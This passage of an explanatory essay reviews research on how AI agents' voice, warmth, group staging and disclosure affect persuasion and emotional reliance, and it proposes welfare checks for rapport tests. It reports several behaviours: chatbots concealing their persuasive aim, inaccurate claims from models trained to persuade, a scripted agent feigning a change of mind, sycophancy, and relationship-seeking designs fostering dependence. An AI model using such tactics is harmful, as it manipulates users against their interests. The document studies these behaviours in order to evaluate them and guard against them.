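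The efficacy measure can't separate manipulation from good argument, because it counts someone who moves money after a clear explanation of risk the same as someone who moves it in a panic. It would help to add a fourth condition in which the model states its goal openly and uses only accurate, relevant reasons. If the steered model had a larger effect than the open model, the difference would be better evidence of successful manipulation.

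An argument full of factual claims may still not be rational persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three large experiments in which language models discussed politics with British adults. Of the eight strategies, instructing the model to supply facts and evidence was the most persuasive. But the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. An invented statistic may contain none of DeepMind's eight cues, so a test of manipulation should also check whether the agent's claims are true.

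DeepMind's results varied by country. Outcomes differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States, so passing a test in one country is weak evidence that a system would pass in another.

The study also used only text. Counting cues in a transcript would miss a guilt appeal made through delivery, such as a long sigh before "No, that's fine, you go."

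### What a voice adds

The clearest evidence on how a voice agent's manner affects behaviour comes from a randomised field experiment with 11,000 truck drivers on the YunYou Freight platform in China (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026, *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*). A voice chatbot contacted the drivers about orders. When it disclosed that it was a chatbot, the response rate fell by about 11%. When it used interjections and filler words, drivers were more likely to respond, talked for longer and were more inclined to accept orders, with increases ranging from about 5.6% to 26.9%. This humanlike speech also offset some of the negative effect of disclosure.

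An "um" gives a driver no information about the load, the route or the pay, even if the longer conversations and more willing partners look like rapport. The result is good for the platform, but it is good for the drivers only if the orders they accepted were worth taking. A researcher could check this by comparing earnings per hour or counting how many drivers later cancelled.

The fillers were not necessarily manipulative. An "um" can signal that a reply is coming while the system prepares it, which makes a call easier to follow, but it can also lead someone to believe that a person is on the line. Fillers are therefore more defensible after the chatbot has identified itself as one.

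Researchers at Brigham Young University compared different voices by having 4,300 people talk by phone with AI agents that tried to change their minds about a political topic. The agents all worked from the same prompt. *The Sound of Persuasion* reports that male and female voices were equally persuasive overall, but female voices, unlike male ones, were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. An average difference of zero can therefore hide effects that depend on both the voice and the position taken.

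*The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from five field experiments with 123,946 outbound chatbot calls. Gentle and stern tones persuaded customers better than a coquettish one, but no voice was best for everyone. The effects varied with the customer's gender, the product's price, the city and the day of the week. A company could use such findings to choose a voice for each customer, and a test of one standard voice would then miss some of the agent's influence.

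None of these three projects compared speech with text, so they can't show whether a voice makes an agent more persuasive. In a small experiment in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 24 people who spoke with a model changed their minds more than a control group did, but they also saw a transcript as they talked, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the voice either. To do that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear or read the same arguments.

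### Warmth doesn't always persuade

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found in an experiment with 407 people in Britain that a warmer agent is not always more persuasive. Participants read about a fictional city that was planning flood barriers. Experts recommended setting aside a budget for the project's risks, and a text assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks.

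The assistant used the same arguments with everyone but varied the presentation. The warm version added greetings, praise and emojis. The contextualised version explained the arguments through the participant's own job, studies or hobbies. The researchers measured persuasion as the fall in participants' confidence in the experts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The plain assistant persuaded people most. Warmth alone and contextualisation alone each reduced the effect by about 7 points. The assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain version. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise or tailoring may have made the assistant seem less competent, or revealed that it was trying to persuade. They also note that contextualised answers were longer, with extra words unrelated to the budget.

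The presentation had no detectable effect on decisions. In every version, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. An agent without charm can evidently lead people away from expert advice, so a low rapport score does not guarantee safety either. Emojis are also a poor substitute for a warm voice, which may affect people without their noticing.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with speech. In *The AI's Poker Face*, 616 people talked aloud with a language model about the merits of feminism. The model argued for one side or the other, or stayed non-directive. It flattered or accommodated the user (*social sycophancy*) in nearly every conversation. This affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with changes in their opinions.

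That result might partly reflect how common the sycophancy was, since a behaviour that hardly varies can't explain much of the variation in anything else. An experiment that switched the sycophancy on and off would be more convincing. In the same study, people's views became more favourable to feminism even after the non-directive conversation, so a chatbot without instructions to persuade is not necessarily a neutral control.

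### A second agent that lets itself be persuaded

In a group, an agent can influence people without addressing them. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested this with 480 people in Japan, who chatted by text with an agent that encouraged them to eat regular or balanced meals. In three of the four conditions, a second agent called Yuu joined the conversation and appeared to be another target of the persuasion.

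Yuu began by raising doubts in all three conditions. In two of them, the software switched Yuu's instructions in the third of five turns, and it then agreed with the persuader. In the other, it never agreed. Yuu and the participant first had a friendly five-turn chat in the condition where it never agreed and in one of the two where it did.

People's attitudes changed more when Yuu was persuaded than when it held out, and most when they had also chatted with Yuu first. Their acceptance rose at the moment Yuu gave in. The experiment had no condition in which Yuu held out and there was no earlier chat, so it can't fully separate the effects of friendliness and agreement. But the pattern suggests that rapport with one agent can help another agent persuade.

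Each of Yuu's messages could pass a check for manipulative language. The problem is the setup, in which Yuu appeared to the participant to weigh the arguments and change its mind, although the outcome was programmed in advance. This is a form of pressure to conform, one of DeepMind's eight cues, but a judge who reads one reply at a time may miss it. A test for groups therefore has to cover every agent's instructions and any coordination between the agents.

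The study aimed to encourage healthy eating, so participants may well have benefited. Under DeepMind's definitions, the staged change of mind would still be a process harm. A lender could use the same set-up to sell loans, with Yuu playing a hesitant customer who decides to sign.

### Disclosing the agent's purpose

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking with an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this knowledge protects people from persuasion. In the study, 1,500 British adults chatted by text with a persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies. Only the notice beside the chatbot varied between participants.

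| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| Label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label alone made no meaningful difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Adding the aim and the instructions cut the shift by about half. The fuller notice quoted an instruction to hide the aim from the user, which would make many people wary. The experiment can't show how much each part of the notice contributed.

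People who saw the fuller notice rated the same chatbot 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale and about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale. Those who saw only the AI label gave it about the same ratings as the control group. Asking users whether they felt manipulated is therefore a weak check, because their answers depend on what they know about the chatbot.

Disclosure doesn't always help this much. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a chatbot that promoted sponsored products. People chose a sponsored product about 61% of the time, and 55.5% of the time when they saw a "Sponsored" label and were warned in advance, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps shoppers already expect some promotion, so they learned little from the warning. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to conceal its intent, people chose a sponsored product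 less often, 40.7% of the time.

Two differences may explain why the truck drivers reacted to disclosure when the AI label failed. Some drivers may have taken the voice for a person's, so the disclosure could give them new information. It also affected whether they responded at all, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to exchange at least two rounds of messages. An identity label might lead people to avoid a conversation without protecting those who stay.

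### Emotional reliance in GPT-Live

An agent can harm its user without trying to change any particular belief. For example, the user may develop *emotional reliance*, an unhealthy dependence on the agent for emotional support. Before launching GPT-Live, OpenAI tested its replies for this problem and compared its scores with those of Advanced Voice Mode. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Real users' prompts | Synthetic prompts |
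|---|---|---|
| Advanced Voice Mode | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| GPT-Live-1 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Advanced Voice Mode mini | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| GPT-Live-1 mini | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The new models did much better on synthetic prompts, which OpenAI wrote from its safety policies and converted to speech. On prompts from real users, one model got slightly worse, falling from 0.88 to 0.82 (not a statistically significant change), and the other stayed the same. OpenAI built the real-prompt test around cases that the older models had handled imperfectly, which should have favoured the new ones, so the lack of improvement is a little more worrying than it first appears.

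The contrast fits OpenAI's caution that real users are more ambiguous than scripted prompts. Failures with real users can be subtler and less severe. The scores don't measure how common emotional reliance is, because OpenAI chose difficult cases for both tests.

In the test with real prompts, OpenAI transcribed the user's speech before generating and judging a reply. The transcript of "I'm glad I've got you to talk to" is the same whether the user laughs or sobs, so the test can't show how the agent would have responded to the tone, though only sobbing may call for a gentle question about friends or family. Judging only the words of the reply also misses the risk that the agent says "You should call your sister" in a hurt voice rather than an encouraging one. A fuller test would keep the audio of both the user and the agent and include recordings in which only the tone changes.

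One good reply can't show that an agent avoids fostering emotional reliance, because dependence develops over many conversations. An agent might encourage a user every evening to see friends, and the user might still see them less each week.

### Trials that last for weeks

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues followed 2,028 British adults who talked with an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it *relationship-seeking*, with more humour, simulated emotion and personal disclosure, or colder and more formal. They randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths of this adjustment.

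On a 100-point scale, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, people became sadder when a conversation ended, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking models. They also came to feel less understood by the model.

Kirk and colleagues describe this as *wanting* something more while *liking* it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. It appeared in 23% of participants. The relationship-seeking models produced about one more case for every 23 people than the colder models did. When people also discussed emotional topics, there was one extra case for every 11 people.

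A short rapport test would have favoured the models with the worse long-term pattern. But the study doesn't show that every warm agent causes dependence. The strongest relationship-seeking version was less appealing than a moderate one, and most people did not show the worse long-term pattern. Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model had no discernible effect on emotional or social health.

Kirk and colleagues did not compare voice with text, but a four-week randomised trial did. It found no difference between two voice modes and text in their effects on loneliness or on socialising with real people, according to *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026). So there is no good evidence that a voice alone makes people more or less lonely, and what they talk about may matter more.

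*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 28-day study of 981 people, apparently the same trial. Participants' preferences shifted from talking to other people towards talking to AI, but only when the daily conversations became personal. In separate experiments with five-minute text chats, even people who had asked for a human partner and got an AI became more willing to choose AI the next time, though they did not rate its support as better than a person's. A user's return is therefore weak evidence that the previous conversation went well.

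A long trial also needs a sensible alternative for comparison. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a study in which 296 new university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. A trial that compared the chatbot with nothing at all might have missed the benefit students could have gained by spending that time with each other.

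### Pairing each score with a check

A test can pair each measure of rapport with a check that the agent should fail if it raised its rapport score at the user's expense.

| Rapport measure | What else could raise it | Check on the user's interests |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the conversation | Politeness, or constant questions from the agent | Ask beforehand how long the user wants to talk, and count attempts to leave |
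| Ratings of warmth or connection | Friendliness that serves a hidden aim | Reveal the agent's instructions and ask for the ratings again |
| Personal disclosures | Pressure to share | Offer to delete them a week later, and ask whether the user regrets sharing them |
| Trust in advice | A confident delivery | Include some harmless wrong advice and record whether the user questions it |
| Coming back the next day | Habit, or distress at stopping | Track enjoyment, sleep and time spent with other people |
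| Agreement within a group | A false impression that others agree | Collect private opinions before and after, and disclose any links between agents |

The second check needs its own control, because ratings might fall after any disclosure: reading an agent's instructions reminds people that it is a product. Researchers could show another group the instructions of an agent whose only aim is to help. If warmth ratings on a 100-point scale fall by 2 points for the helpful agent and by 12 for one with a sales target, about 10 points of the second agent's rating depended on users not knowing its aim.

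Users' choices also need to be compared between agents. Suppose two voice agents each offer a phone contract to 1,000 callers. The plain agent sells 200 contracts, and 30 of the buyers say a month later that they regret it. The warm agent has better rapport ratings and sells 300, but 120 buyers regret it. That is 100 more sales and 90 more regretted ones. The warm agent's overall regret rate is 40%, but up to 90% of its additional sales may have gone to people who would have been better off not buying. The share is lower if the warm agent also caused regret among people who would have bought from either agent.

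Regret is an imperfect measure of whether a purchase served someone's interests, because people justify their purchases to themselves and some who were misled never find out. Where possible, researchers should add a measure that doesn't depend on the caller's opinion, such as whether the contract cost more than their previous one for the same service.

The developer should report the rapport score and the check separately, because in an average, a high rapport score can offset harm to users. The developer should also set a limit for the check before the trial, such as the highest acceptable rate of regret.

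### What EU law bans

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also bans systems that materially distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply whether the distortion is the aim or only the effect, so a company can't defend itself by saying that it meant no harm.

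However, these two bans apply only where the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Akbulut and colleagues point out that this standard is narrower than their own, which also covers manipulation that does little or no harm. They include such cases partly because inflicting serious harm in an experiment would be unethical, and partly because small harms to many people could add up. An agent that used guilt appeals in a third of its replies would do badly on their propensity measure but might not break the law.

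Article 5 separately bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban doesn't require proof of harm. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, which can include a voice or a face, so the definition doesn't cover inferring anger from the wording of an email.

The ban affects some of the most appealing uses of socially skilled agents. If Omar and Nadia are colleagues, an agent that infers from their voices in a staff meeting that they are angry could be illegal, even if it calms them down. A school's AI language tutor that detects a pupil's frustration from her tone could also be illegal. The ban doesn't cover the same inference about a couple arguing at home or a frightened customer calling a bank, but the bank could not use it to monitor the emotions of its own call-centre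 staff.
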